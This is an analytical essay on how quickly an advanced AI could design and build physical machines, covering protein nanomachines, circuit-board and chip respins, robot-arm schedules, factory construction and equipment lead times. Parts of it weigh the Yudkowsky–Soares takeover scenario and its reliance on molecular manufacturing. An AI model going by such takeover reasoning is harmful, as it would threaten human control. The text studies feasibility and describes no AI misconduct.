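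For materials, the best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which mixes powders, bakes them and examines the products with X-rays. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. The A-Lab's best-known early paper claimed dozens of new materials within days. Checking that claim took far longer than making the samples, and the researchers later had to correct the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new.

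AI agents may also plan poorly when each experiment is slow. Feng (2026), in *SlowLab*, gave three low-cost language models a simulated year to find the best climate settings for a greenhouse. They did clearly worse than a standard statistical method. The models twice planted all the compartments at once, so measurements taken while the crops grew never affected what they planted. Stronger models might do better, and the greenhouse was simulated, but the same approach would waste time in any laboratory where results take months.

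### The argument for protein machines

Protein orders matter to forecasts of fast takeoff mainly because proteins might be a first step towards far more capable small machines. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*. It depends on whether such machines are possible, whether an AI could design them, and how long they would take to build. Strong evidence on one of these questions may not settle the others.

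Cells already contain molecular machines. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, and another protein makes the cell's fuel with a spinning rotor. Ribosomes make proteins by linking amino acids in whatever order genetic instructions specify. Proteins also help build materials that are not protein, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose a sequence in which ribosomes make proteins, the proteins make tools from stronger materials, and those tools make better ones.

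They expect large improvements because evolution can add a part only if each intermediate step is useful, whereas an engineer can build something that is useless until it is complete. The forces that hold folded proteins in shape are also at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. The supplement cites calculations by the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes machines that place atoms one by one, including factories that copy themselves every hour. It also cites Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial blood cell with diamond walls, which would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume.

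Protein machines work in water in nature. This is weaker evidence that diamond machines can work, and nobody has built one. According to the supplement, Freitas's exact design might well fail.

### Chemical and engineering objections

The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that no machine could place atoms one by one. He said such a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit around the reaction and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler replied that the machines in *Nanosystems* need no such fingers and would instead bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as ribosomes do.

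Smalley then objected that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, where chemists can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that later machines would work without water. The supplement's examples of bone and wood, along with bacteria that grow crystals of magnetite, a magnetic iron mineral, show that proteins can produce hard materials in water. But none of these examples makes diamond or a machine that works dry. The argument's largest gap is probably how to get from wet protein tools to dry machines. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate this kind of manufacturing would be.

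Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter suggested that the first protein machines might take instructions from a loudspeaker. One engineering objection is that a speaker could not aim at one molecular machine among billions, because even at 20 kilohertz, the upper limit of human hearing, a sound wave in water is about 7.5 cm long. Defenders reply that a small device can detect a long wave, and that each machine could respond only to its own code. This would solve the aiming problem, but each machine would need a way to recognize its code, which makes the first design harder.

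### Designing the parts

Yudkowsky and Soares think designing such machines is mostly a matter of thinking, and AI's progress with proteins gives this view some support. In 2020, AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of natural proteins. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested proteins designed by a newer program, AlphaProteo, each meant to bind to one of eight chosen targets. The share of designs that worked ranged from 9% to 88% across seven of the targets, and none worked for the eighth.

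Designing a protein that sticks to a target is much easier than designing part of a machine, because the part has to move in the right order, use energy and fit its neighbours. The rotor protein in human cells has 29 chains. If each newly designed chain had an independent 50% chance of working, all 29 would work about once in 500 million attempts. If the designer instead ordered ten versions of each chain, or 290 genes in a single round, the chance of getting at least one working version of every chain would be about 97%. This works only if the designer can test each chain alone, and many parts of a machine do nothing useful until the others are present.

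The timeline in the 2008 scenario begins once an AI can design proteins for specific roles in a complex chemical process. AI can design some useful proteins but not yet a whole system of them, so the absence of molecular factories in 2026 is only weak evidence against the scenario.

### Time to build them

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a short testing phase but call this a guess. They add that even if such machines are possible, early smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to build them. The takeover story in their book deliberately doesn't use them.

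Fast delivery supports the argument by shortening each round of experiments. At ten days per round, five rounds would take seven weeks and fifty would take more than 16 months. The number of rounds an AI would need depends on how far intelligence can replace experiments, and we can't infer this from delivery times. A protein that arrives within a week may still fold wrongly, fail to do its job, or work alone but not with the molecules around it.

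Artificial substitutes for the ribosome have so far been crude and slow. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester made a small artificial molecule that joins amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome can add around 20 a second. A better designer might close much of that gap, but it would have to use untested parts.

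## Repeated testing and the full schedule for one machine

Each new version of a machine repeats most of the ordering, manufacturing, shipping and testing, so the case for very fast hardware depends on how often an AI's first version would work.

### Why the first version often fails

Some faults come from physics that the designer left out of the model. A robot arm's motors may meet their datasheet specifications, yet the arm shakes whenever it stops because its brackets bend slightly and its cables drag. An engineer can simulate both effects, but only after realizing that they matter and measuring how stiff the real joints are.

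Parts also vary, so a design that works with one set of joints may be too imprecise with the next, even if every joint is within the manufacturer's tolerances. For example, a tenth of a degree of play in a joint near the base can move the tip of a 60 cm arm by about a millimetre.

Assembly errors are usually easier to fix. If a worker fits a connector backwards, the design is fine and a technician may be able to repair the machine the same day. Technicians can also cut a wrong track on a circuit board and solder a wire in its place, and many other faults need only new software. Such repairs are enough for someone who wants one working machine, but a company about to make thousands usually needs a respin, which is another manufacturing round with the fault corrected.

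Incomplete instructions cause faults that simulation can't reveal, because the factory builds something different from what the designer simulated. In *When Quick-Turn Rigid-Flex Goes Wrong*, Dunn (2026) explains that design software has no layer for marking where the stiff and bendable sections of a circuit board meet, so the designer has to describe that zone in notes to the factory. If the notes are missing, the factory guesses, and the board may crack only after someone has installed and bent it. Dunn also recalls an urgent job that faced a two-week delay over one question about how the layers were stacked. A 15-minute conversation with the factory before layout can prevent such a delay.

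### How many versions boards and chips need

Circuit board teams are often said to allow for three to five respins when they plan a project. I-Connect007 published this figure in Quilter's announcement of Project Speedrun, the computer that booted at the first attempt. Quilter sells software meant to avoid respins.

Survey data give a slightly lower number. Siemens' *Design today, reuse tomorrow* (2026) cites a study by the research company Lifecycle Insights, in which boards averaged 2.9 respins before volume production. Each respin added about two weeks and more than $28,000 in materials. An average project would make about four versions and spend nearly six weeks on respins. *Digital Transformation*, a 2021 column in Design007 Magazine, cites an earlier Lifecycle Insights average of 2.8 and adds that managers often plan for three or four.

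Another figure from the same research company is more than twice as high. Lifecycle Insights' *The 2021 Shift-Left Strategy for Electronics Benchmark Report* (2021) uses an average of 6.2 "respins or prototypes" per project, from more than 1,650 respondents in six studies. That average probably includes prototypes of whole systems with several boards, so 2.9 is the better estimate for a single board. All these numbers are based on survey answers from companies, and Siemens, which sells board design software, has an interest in them.

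Companies make some of these versions by choice. An engineer told I-Connect007 that the network equipment company 3Com used to assume it would have to revise and remake the board, so it rushed out a prototype to give its staff something to work on. The prototype was almost never right. For a human team, another board can be cheaper than more weeks of checking. An AI that could do those weeks of checking overnight would probably build fewer versions.

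Chip designers have stronger reasons to get the first version right. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, an advanced set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars and manufacturing a revised version adds months, yet the first version rarely goes into production. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% two years earlier. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives 24% for the survey before that and about 30% as the historical level.

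The long decline may partly reflect who answered the survey. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 participants working on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Recruitment changed in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable, and many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to design. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that in 2024 the decline was especially large among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. Harry Foster, who wrote up the 2026 results, cautions that the data don't establish any single cause.

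Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can pass every check, with each block correct and the software starting up on an emulated version, and still fail when hardware, software and power management interact in real use. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey came from design errors that followed specification changes, and that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. An AI that wrote its own specification and kept to it might avoid many of these errors. It could also use a faulty chip if software could work around the fault, so 5% is too pessimistic for someone who needs a single machine.

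### The argument for few physical tests

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a short testing phase because they think an AI far more intelligent than people would find many ways to avoid waiting for results. They make this argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the online supplement to their book.

A mind that thinks thousands of times faster than people might notice that existing data already answer the question. It could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones run at the same time. It could also combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards, which is laborious for people but would be quick at that speed. Or it could build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

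Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes. Programmers release versions that don't quite work because they can change them cheaply, while engineers think much harder about a probe because they can't easily fix it after launch. This is good evidence that the number of rounds depends on how much each round costs. But probe engineers also spend years testing hardware on the ground. In 2018, after more than a decade of careful design, an acoustic test of the James Webb Space Telescope shook screws and washers loose from its sunshield cover.

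Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein's theory of general relativity as an example of learning a lot from little data. They say that it took eight years to test the theory on new data, by measuring how the sun bends starlight during the 1919 eclipse, but that the wait did not slow science because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The eight years are right only if counted from Einstein's first prediction in 1911, which was half the correct value. Einstein corrected it in 1915 by further reasoning, before anyone had measured the bending, so the example supports their point better than their version of it does.

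It is less helpful for hardware. A law of physics is the same everywhere, and astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit long before Einstein needed the data, but nobody has measured the friction in a joint that left the factory last week. An AI could infer that joints vary and design a heavier or less precise arm that tolerates the variation, but it couldn't deduce which of the six joints in the box was bad.

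### How far simulation has replaced tests

The test flights needed to certify an aircraft typically take 12 to 18 months (Button, *Aerospace America*, 2022), so aircraft makers have good reason to fly fewer of them. They have used simulation for decades, but certification is still "fundamentally built upon physical testing", according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (2025), by Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues at Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center. Regulators have accepted simulation for some changes, such as large antennas, since the early 2000s. Boeing's chief aerodynamicist told Button that simulation could eventually replace half of the flights.

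Simulations predict steady cruising well but have trouble with the turbulent air around a wing that is about to stall. Two common methods can differ by 10–15% in the lift they predict at that limit. In 2022, simulating a whole aircraft in an extreme manoeuvre with the more accurate method took 10,000 to 100,000 processor cores. An AI with enough computers could run such simulations routinely. A harder problem, according to Stanford aerospace engineer Juan Alonso, is that nobody knows how large the errors are.

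An AI would probably need less testing for its own machines than certification requires, because a robot arm in an empty room can fail several times, while an airliner must almost never fail. People also sometimes skip simulations that would have helped. In 2011 a Gulfstream jet crashed during a take-off test, killing all four people on board. Investigators concluded that a simulation could have shown that the target speed was too low.

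Rocket engines are a closer comparison. Noyron, software from the Dubai company LEAP 71, designs engines from a specification. The first Noyron engine worked on its first firing in 2024, according to *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* describes two larger engines that went from specification to firing in less than three weeks. One ran steadily. The other reached full pressure, but the company fired it only once because of startup problems.

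That is very fast for a rocket engine, and software designed the parts. But LEAP 71 had fired about one engine a month for 18 months, each deliberately different, and used the results to improve the software. Its chief executive claims that its kerosene engines now work the first time, but that methane engines, like these two, do not yet. The company needs few rounds for each new engine partly because it has already done many on similar ones. An AI could use other people's test results in the same way for ordinary boards and motors, but far less for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

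In ordinary electronics, the gains from simulation have been modest. Lifecycle Insights found that companies using the most advanced methods, including digital prototypes, needed 5.5 respins or prototypes per project, 11% fewer than the 6.2 at the least advanced companies. Another survey, cited in Design007 Magazine, found a 27% reduction in physical prototypes. Both figures describe human teams, whose simulators mostly checked one property at a time, such as heat or signal quality, so they are weak evidence about an AI that could check all of them together.

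Chip designers run very large simulations. In April 2026, Siemens and Nvidia announced that they had run tens of trillions of clock cycles of an unbuilt chip within days (Knowles (2026), in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*). A real chip running at two billion cycles a second completes ten trillion in under an hour and a half. Engineers can therefore test far more situations in a day on the finished chip than on a model of it, and some faults appear only on the finished chip.

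### Many versions at once

A customer with enough money can also build several versions in the same round. If each has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But versions from the same designer often share mistakes. If there is a 30% chance that the same wrong assumption makes all ten fail, the chance that at least one works falls to 62%.

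The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten uncertain choices with two options each give 1,024 designs, too many to build separately. A designer can often put both options for each choice on one board and select between them with switches or software, so one board covers all 1,024 designs. This is a practical form of Yudkowsky and Soares's device that works whichever guess is right, but it covers only the uncertainties the designer thought of.

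Some tests have to follow others. If an arm's power supply fails when someone switches it on, engineers have to fix it before they can learn that the second joint overheats after an hour. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises this as a general objection to forecasts that assume more researchers can always speed up progress. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

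GPT-5's work with Ginkgo fits this objection, since it tested thousands of recipes per round but each round still took about a month. Trammell doesn't treat the limit as fixed, and still expects automated research to produce very fast technological progress. An accurate enough simulator would let engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and better robots could later rebuild it faster. So the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly about how quickly an AI could develop these tools, which few people have tried to measure.

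### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time. In its usual form, Amdahl's law is:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If design takes 8 of a project's 20 weeks, p is 0.4. Instant design would cut the project to 12 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.7. Design that is ten times faster would cut it to 12.8 weeks, so going from ten times faster to instant saves less than six days.

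Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the same point with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes.

The law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but better design can also remove whole rounds. If the other 12 weeks were three four-week rounds and the AI's first version worked, the speed-up would be fivefold.

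Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought much more about how capable AI might become than about how hard particular technologies are to build. It suggests choosing a specific technology, stating assumptions about the AI, and estimating how long development would take. A small robot arm is a modest example, but most of the steps in developing one have known times.

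### One arm from stocked parts

The arm has a reach of 60 cm and six joints, each a stocked unit containing a motor and gears. Its brackets are 3D-printed or machined, and its one custom circuit board has four layers. In the fast case, an AI designs the arm in a day, every part is in stock and suppliers meet their quickest advertised times. The typical case assumes a competent team in late 2026 with current AI tools and ordinary service from suppliers. Both cases assume a supplier that already knows the customer and a first version that works. All times are in calendar days.

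| Stage | Fast | Typical | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (assumed) | 1 | 14 | Yes |
| Ordering and file checks | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Custom board, assembled and delivered | 4 | 15 | Yes |
| Joints and other stocked parts | 3 | 5 | No |
| Brackets | 3 | 10 | No |
| Building the arm (assumed) | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Testing (assumed) | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| **Total** | **9** | **42** | |
| **One extra round for the board** | **+9** | **+24** | |

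The board typically takes 15 days: four for fabrication, three for delays caused by the shortage, five for assembly and three for the courier. Instant design would cut the typical total to 28 days, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Switching to the quickest board service would save only 5 days, because the brackets would then hold up the build. Using the quickest service for the brackets as well would save 10 days in total, without any AI.

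In the typical case, the extra round is assumed to take four days to correct the design, one to order the new board, 15 to receive it, one to fit it and three to test it. The correction may take longer if the fault is hard to find. In an example from EMA, which sells board design software, three senior engineers spend two weeks finding the cause and redesigning the board. With the survey average of 2.9 respins, the typical arm would take about 16 weeks, though a technician could probably repair some of the faults by hand.

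Paying for faster boards is usually worthwhile for a human team too. The engineer who described 3Com's prototypes to I-Connect007 also recalled a project that cost nearly $2 million a week. Its managers wouldn't spend about $5,000 more to get a board in three days instead of ten until the engineer showed them the project's weekly cost.

Both totals depend on stock, and a single irreplaceable chip with a 26-week lead time would stretch the typical schedule to about seven months.

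### The same arm with a custom chip

Suppose the arm needs a custom motor-control chip, made on an older 180 nm process with 25 mask layers. In the fast case, the AI designs the chip in two weeks and buys a full set of masks, and the foundry matches the best factories' pace of 0.8 days per layer. In the typical case, a team takes six months to design it and joins a quarterly shared run. Everything else is ready before the chip arrives, so every stage in the table is on the critical path.

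| Stage | Fast | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design (assumed) | 14 | 180 |
| File checks, or waiting for the shared run | 1 | 45 |
| Manufacture and delivery of sample chips | 33 | 135 |
| Mounting the chip on the board, and delivery | 3 | 8 |
| Building and testing the arm (assumed) | 3 | 17 |
| **Total** | **54** | **385** |
| **One extra round for the chip** | **+43** | **+235** |

The 33 days consist of seven for masks, 20 in the wafer factory, four for packaging and testing samples, and two for the courier. The typical case is optimistic for a complex chip. An interview on the industry website SemiWiki puts the time from concept to first samples at two to three years, with another 12 to 18 months to reach production.

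Instant design would cut the typical total from 385 days to 205. An extra round, or respin, matters more for the chip than for the board, because few chips are ready for production at the first attempt. One respin would bring the total to 97 days in the fast case (assuming three days of redesign) and about 20 months in the typical case (assuming 30). If the foundry had set some wafers aside with ten layers still to add, and the fault affected only those layers, the fast respin would take 31 days instead of 43.

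An AI that needed the machine quickly would avoid all this if it could. Using an in-stock microcontroller or programmable chip would bring the schedule back to 9 or 42 days.

### A hundred thousand arms

Each arm needs six joints, so 100,000 arms need 600,000. AgiBot's humanoid robots used roughly 450,000 sets of joint parts in nine months, or about 1,670 a day. The fast case assumes suppliers deliver at twice that rate, with the first joints arriving 60 days after the order. The typical case assumes AgiBot's rate and a four-month wait for the first joints, but the scarcest part in that case is a microcontroller with a 52-week lead time.

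| Stage on the critical path | Fast | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 18 (two rounds) | 90 (three rounds) |
| Trial builds before ordering scarce parts (assumed) | 0 | 120 |
| Wait for the scarcest part | 60 (joints) | 364 (microcontroller) |
| Production | 180 (limited by joints) | 180 (limited by assembly) |
| Finishing the last batch (assumed) | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **265** | **761** |
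| **One extra prototype round** | **+9** | **+24** |

In the fast case, the customer orders moulds and joints as soon as the second prototype works. The moulds are ready by day 67, and a single 30-day trial build ends on day 97. A 1,000-hour endurance test has also finished by then. The factory then has to average about 600 arms a day, roughly one and a half times Ford's average daily output of ventilators. The fast schedule also requires a microcontroller that is available in volume within about eight weeks.

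The boards don't determine the schedule in either case. If each is 10 by 10 cm, 100,000 of them need 1,000 square metres of ordinary laminate, a large but not extraordinary order. In the typical case, even a four-month backlog at the board factory would end long before the microcontrollers arrived.

Instant design would save only about 22 of the typical 761 days. Choosing a microcontroller with an eight-week lead time would shorten the wait for that part by 44 weeks, but the last arm would be ready only about nine weeks sooner because the joints would then delay production.

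Faults cause much longer delays once volume orders have started. Suppose the trial build in the fast case shows that the joints wear out too quickly. It takes nine days to test a new joint, 60 for the first delivery and 180 for the rest, so the last arm arrives 88 days late. Ordering two different joints at the start would give some protection, but if they came from the same suppliers, each would arrive at half the rate.

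## Building new factories and production equipment

When the factories that make a part are full, a large customer has to wait for someone to build more capacity. The fastest big recent projects took four to ten months from the start of site work to the first output, while chip factories usually take two to four years. In late 2026, the building is often ready long before the machines, some of which take two and a half years to arrive.

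### From an empty site to full output

A company first needs building permits and a site with water, road access and enough electricity. Builders then level the ground, pour foundations, put up the frame and roof, and install pipes, cables and ventilation. A chip factory also needs a cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Technicians install the machines, and engineers make test products until customers accept the results, a step called qualification. Output then rises over several months as workers find faults and yield improves.

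Many of these steps can overlap. A company can order machines and apply for a grid connection before it has a building permit, and it can install machines at one end of a building while builders finish the other. But it can't install a machine before there is a floor to put it on, or qualify a product while one of the necessary machines is missing. A rough formula is:

**time to first qualified output = longest of (permits + building, machine delivery, power connection) + installation + qualification**

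Suppose permits take 6 months, construction 12, machine delivery 30, the power connection 24, installation 3 and qualification 6. Done one after another, these steps would take 81 months. If machine delivery and the power connection start at the same time as permitting, the project would take 39 months. Cutting machine delivery to 6 months would only shorten the project to 33, because installation could not start until the power was connected. Using on-site generators as well would shorten it to 27.

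### Fast and ordinary projects

The dates below come from company announcements and begin with the first work on site, so they leave out the search for a site and often some of the permitting.

| Project | Start | First output | Months | What it reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus data centre, Memphis | 2024 | 2024 | 4 | Empty factory, standard servers |
| Tesla grid batteries, Shanghai | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 | Existing product, bought cells |
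| Tesla cars, Shanghai | January 2019 | October 2019 | About 10 | Existing car |
| Tesla cars, Texas | July 2020 | Late 2021 | About 17 | Existing car, partly redesigned |
| Tesla cars, near Berlin | February 2020 | March 2022 | 25 | Existing car |
| TTM circuit boards, Malaysia | 2022 | Opened April 2024 | About 24 | Methods from TTM's other plants |
| TSMC chips, Tainan, Taiwan | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | About 27 | Little: a new 5 nm process |
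| TSMC chips, Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 | Older processes from Taiwan |
| TSMC chips, Arizona | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 43 | 4 nm process from Taiwan |

Colossus, a supercomputer built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is the usual example of how fast a determined company can build. xAI says it took 122 days to get 100,000 Nvidia processors running and another 92 days to double the number. Nvidia's chief executive said 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training.

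xAI built its Colossus data centre in a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had left, so it needed no new foundations, walls or roof. The local grid could at first supply only a small part of the electricity, and xAI generated the rest with gas turbines on trailers. The county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the first ones started running. Environmental groups argued that xAI had needed the permit from the start. A data centre also needs little qualification testing, because its computers arrive already tested. Colossus is therefore strong evidence of how fast a company can fill an existing building with finished machines, but not of how fast anyone can build a factory to make something new.

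Tesla's Shanghai car factory is better evidence of how fast a new factory can be built, because it started as an empty field. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and produced the first cars about 15 months later. The local government arranged land and permits quickly, and Chinese banks lent the money. Tesla already knew how to build the car, and it bought battery cells from other companies instead of waiting to make its own.

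A circuit-board plant takes time to reach useful output after it opens. TTM, an American board maker, was still raising output at its Malaysian plant in 2025, a year after the opening ceremony, and the low output was reducing the company's profit margin.

### The same company in different countries

TSMC took about 16 months longer in Arizona than in Tainan, even though the Arizona factory copied a process TSMC already ran and the Tainan factory introduced a new one. In 2023 TSMC said Arizona had too few workers experienced in installing chip-making equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. In January 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, also blamed permits, saying each step needed one and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. The pandemic probably contributed too.

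The average gap across the whole industry is smaller. In a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 584 days from the start of construction to production in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. The American average rose to 918 days in the 2010s. The Arizona factory took even longer, at roughly 1,300 days.

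TSMC opened its Kumamoto factory after 22 months of round-the-clock construction, but volume production did not start for another ten months. Those months went mostly to installing machines and qualifying the chips, so faster construction would not have shortened them.

### Waiting for machines

Chip-making machines normally arrive three to six months after they are ordered, according to *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다* (권, 2026), a report in a Korean electronics newspaper. By November 2026 the wait had at least doubled, and for some machines it exceeded two years. The largest toolmakers, including ASML and Applied Materials, had nearly finished signing contracts for 2028 deliveries, and some were already discussing orders for 2029. A new buyer may therefore wait more than two years even for a machine that takes six months to build.

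Circuit-board machines have similar waits. In October, Unimicron's chairman, S. C. Chien, reported a wait of 30 months for some key equipment. According to TechRadar, Chien said that more than 80% of equipment took longer than usual to arrive, but only a little over a fifth took more than twice as long. Thirty months is therefore the extreme, but it can still delay a whole factory, which can't open until its last machine arrives.

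| Equipment | Normal lead time | Recent lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for chip substrates | About 6 months | Up to about 30 months |
| Chip-making machines | 3–6 months | At least double, over 2 years for some |
| EUV lithography machines | 12–18 months | Probably 2029 delivery for a new buyer |
| Standard machine tools | From stock to 4 months | Probably somewhat longer |
| Large custom machine tools | 6–12 months or more | Probably longer |
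| Large power transformers | About 1 year | About 2½ years |
| Large gas turbines | About 2 years | 3–5 years, sometimes 7 |

A chip substrate is a small, dense circuit board that connects a chip to the main board. The recent figures for transformers and turbines are from 2025. The figures for machine tools and normal EUV deliveries are rough industry norms. The EUV estimate for new buyers is based on ASML's order book for 2028, which is nearly full.

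The supply of EUV machines, which only ASML sells, may limit advanced chip production more than factory construction does. *Gudeng flags EUV supply constraints as advanced-chip expansion accelerates* (Huang, 2026) reports that Bill Chiu, who runs Gudeng, a Taiwanese supplier to chip factories, called getting these machines the biggest constraint, ahead of building factories.

Most reports of the longest waits rely on unnamed people in the industry, and many repeat one Korean newspaper, so they don't independently confirm each other. Unimicron's spending suggests that its chairman meant what he said. In late October its board approved another NT$50.9 billion to order equipment with long lead times early, its fourth increase of the year (EconoTimes' *AI Demand Stretches FC-BGA Equipment Lead Times to 30 Months* (2026)). The effect on finished factories is less clear. Wang (2026) reports in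 *Samsung Electro-Mechanics' US$5.1 billion expansion faces equipment supply constraints* that the Korean company's substrate project could run short of machines, but that nobody had confirmed a delay.

### From a board line to a motor

A substrate maker needs machines for a new line that bond and cut the boards and coat them with metal. These machines need precision motors, drives and controllers, mostly from Japan, and more advanced machines depend on these parts more. Eastmoney's *交期拉长4倍！半导体基板设备现短缺 拿货需等30个月* (2026) quotes the head of a company that makes bonding machines, who said Japanese parts the company could once buy at any time now took about half a year to arrive.

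Half a year accounts for only part of a 30-month wait. The rest probably comes from the machine maker's order backlog and from scarcer parts. A Korean maker of laser machines for chip factories faced a wait of up to 40 months for one Japanese part, according to Eastmoney's *供应严重短缺！韩国半导体零部件交货周期拉长 有设备商或要等40个月* (2026). The company offered to pay extra for faster delivery, but the supplier had no spare capacity. If the part were ordered in December 2026 and arrived 40 months later, the machine could not ship before April 2030. With three months for installation and six for qualification, the new line would start in early 2031.

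Mineral shortages can also delay production equipment. *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese export controls have caused a shortage of parts made with germanium and disrupted the production of laser machines. Germanium is transparent to infrared light, so it is useful for lenses in some industrial lasers. Building a new motor factory would not speed up production of a machine that lacks such a lens.

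These delays add up only when each company waits for an order before buying its own parts. Keeping parts in stock would remove the wait here too, but few companies hold years' worth of an expensive part in case demand surges unexpectedly.

Rapid growth also affects machine makers far more than it affects their customers. Suppose board makers own 1,000 drills that last ten years, so they normally buy 100 replacements a year. If they add 20% to capacity in one year, they need 300 drills, and orders triple. If they then stop growing, they need about 120 a year, and a drill maker that had tripled its capacity would have 60% of it idle.

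TSMC's orders show how hard such a jump is to plan for. Eastmoney reports that by July 2026 TSMC wanted 1.9 times as many machines for the year as it had estimated at the end of 2025. Toolmakers that had prepared for the first estimate could have supplied only about half of the machines TSMC now wanted.

An AI could probably shorten some of these waits by redesigning a machine to use parts from another supplier. Some evidence suggests that a second source helps. Waits for parts grew by about 50% at a Korean packaging-equipment company that buys from domestic suppliers, but went from four months to ten at a maker of deposition machines. The substitute parts would need the usual testing, though, and the machine's owner would also have to show customers that the boards or chips it makes are still good.

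### Electricity

A large factory or data centre may need as much power as a city, and connecting it can require new lines, a substation and transformers. In mid-2025 the research company Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for large power transformers at 128 weeks. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, and the cores need a special steel that few mills make.

Building a power station on site may not be quicker. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, said in late 2025 that it had sold its production through 2028 and had little left for 2029. Turbine makers were expanding cautiously because orders had collapsed after earlier booms.

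Customers who can use many small generators have better options. Besides trailer-mounted turbines like those at Colossus, they can use diesel and gas engines, solar panels with batteries, or fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy says it delivered a system for an Oracle data centre in 55 days. These options usually cost more per unit of electricity, and they would run short too if every new factory tried to use them.

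### Permits

A permit can hold up a nearly finished plant, as happened at Tesla's factory near Berlin, which was planned to open in July 2021. German law let Tesla build at its own risk under provisional permits, so most of the construction overlapped with the review, but the company could not sell cars from the factory until the final permit arrived in March 2022. Tesla caused some of the delay by adding a battery-cell plant to its application partway through, which led to another round of public consultation.

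Germany was much faster a few months later, when it needed to replace Russian gas. A special law let officials skip the usual environmental assessment for some gas terminals, and builders finished a new pier at Wilhelmshaven in 194 days. The terminal itself was an existing ship that the government had leased. A government can therefore remove most of a permit delay when it wants to, but a private customer can't count on this. Faster permits also carry risks, because the reviews exist to catch pollution and other harm to people nearby.

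Some delays blamed on permits have several causes. The memory maker Micron announced a huge factory complex in New York State in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026. Environmental review took much of that time, but memory prices also crashed in 2023, and Micron chose to build in Idaho first.

### Doubts about lasting demand

Companies also lose time before a project starts, while they decide whether to build. Makers of precision parts need two to three years to expand, and many outside China doubt that demand from AI will last that long, according to 俊熹 (2026), in *半导体设备交期翻倍，一石激起千层浪*. The article also warns that the new chip capacity due in 2027 and 2028 could turn the shortage into a surplus if AI investment slows. Caution is therefore reasonable for each company, but it prolongs the shortage.

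Intel's factory in Ohio shows how long such a delay can be. Intel broke ground in 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. In February 2025, after heavy losses, it moved the date to 2030 or 2031, at least five years later than planned. This delay is far longer than the permit delay near Berlin, even though Intel already had the land and had begun construction.

Customers can reduce the doubt by sharing the risk. Taiwan's three leading substrate makers restarted their expansion once they could see orders two to three years ahead (Wang, 2026, *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play*). Nvidia, Intel and AMD have since paid Taiwanese substrate makers more than $5 billion in deposits, according to Eastmoney's article on substrate machines. An AI with enough money could pay similar deposits to the companies that make motors, lenses and glass fabric, which get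 less attention from large customers.

Deposits work better for starting an expansion than for speeding one up. Some substrate makers have offered to pay for machines in advance and still face long waits, because the machine makers are short of parts.

### Two copper-foil plants

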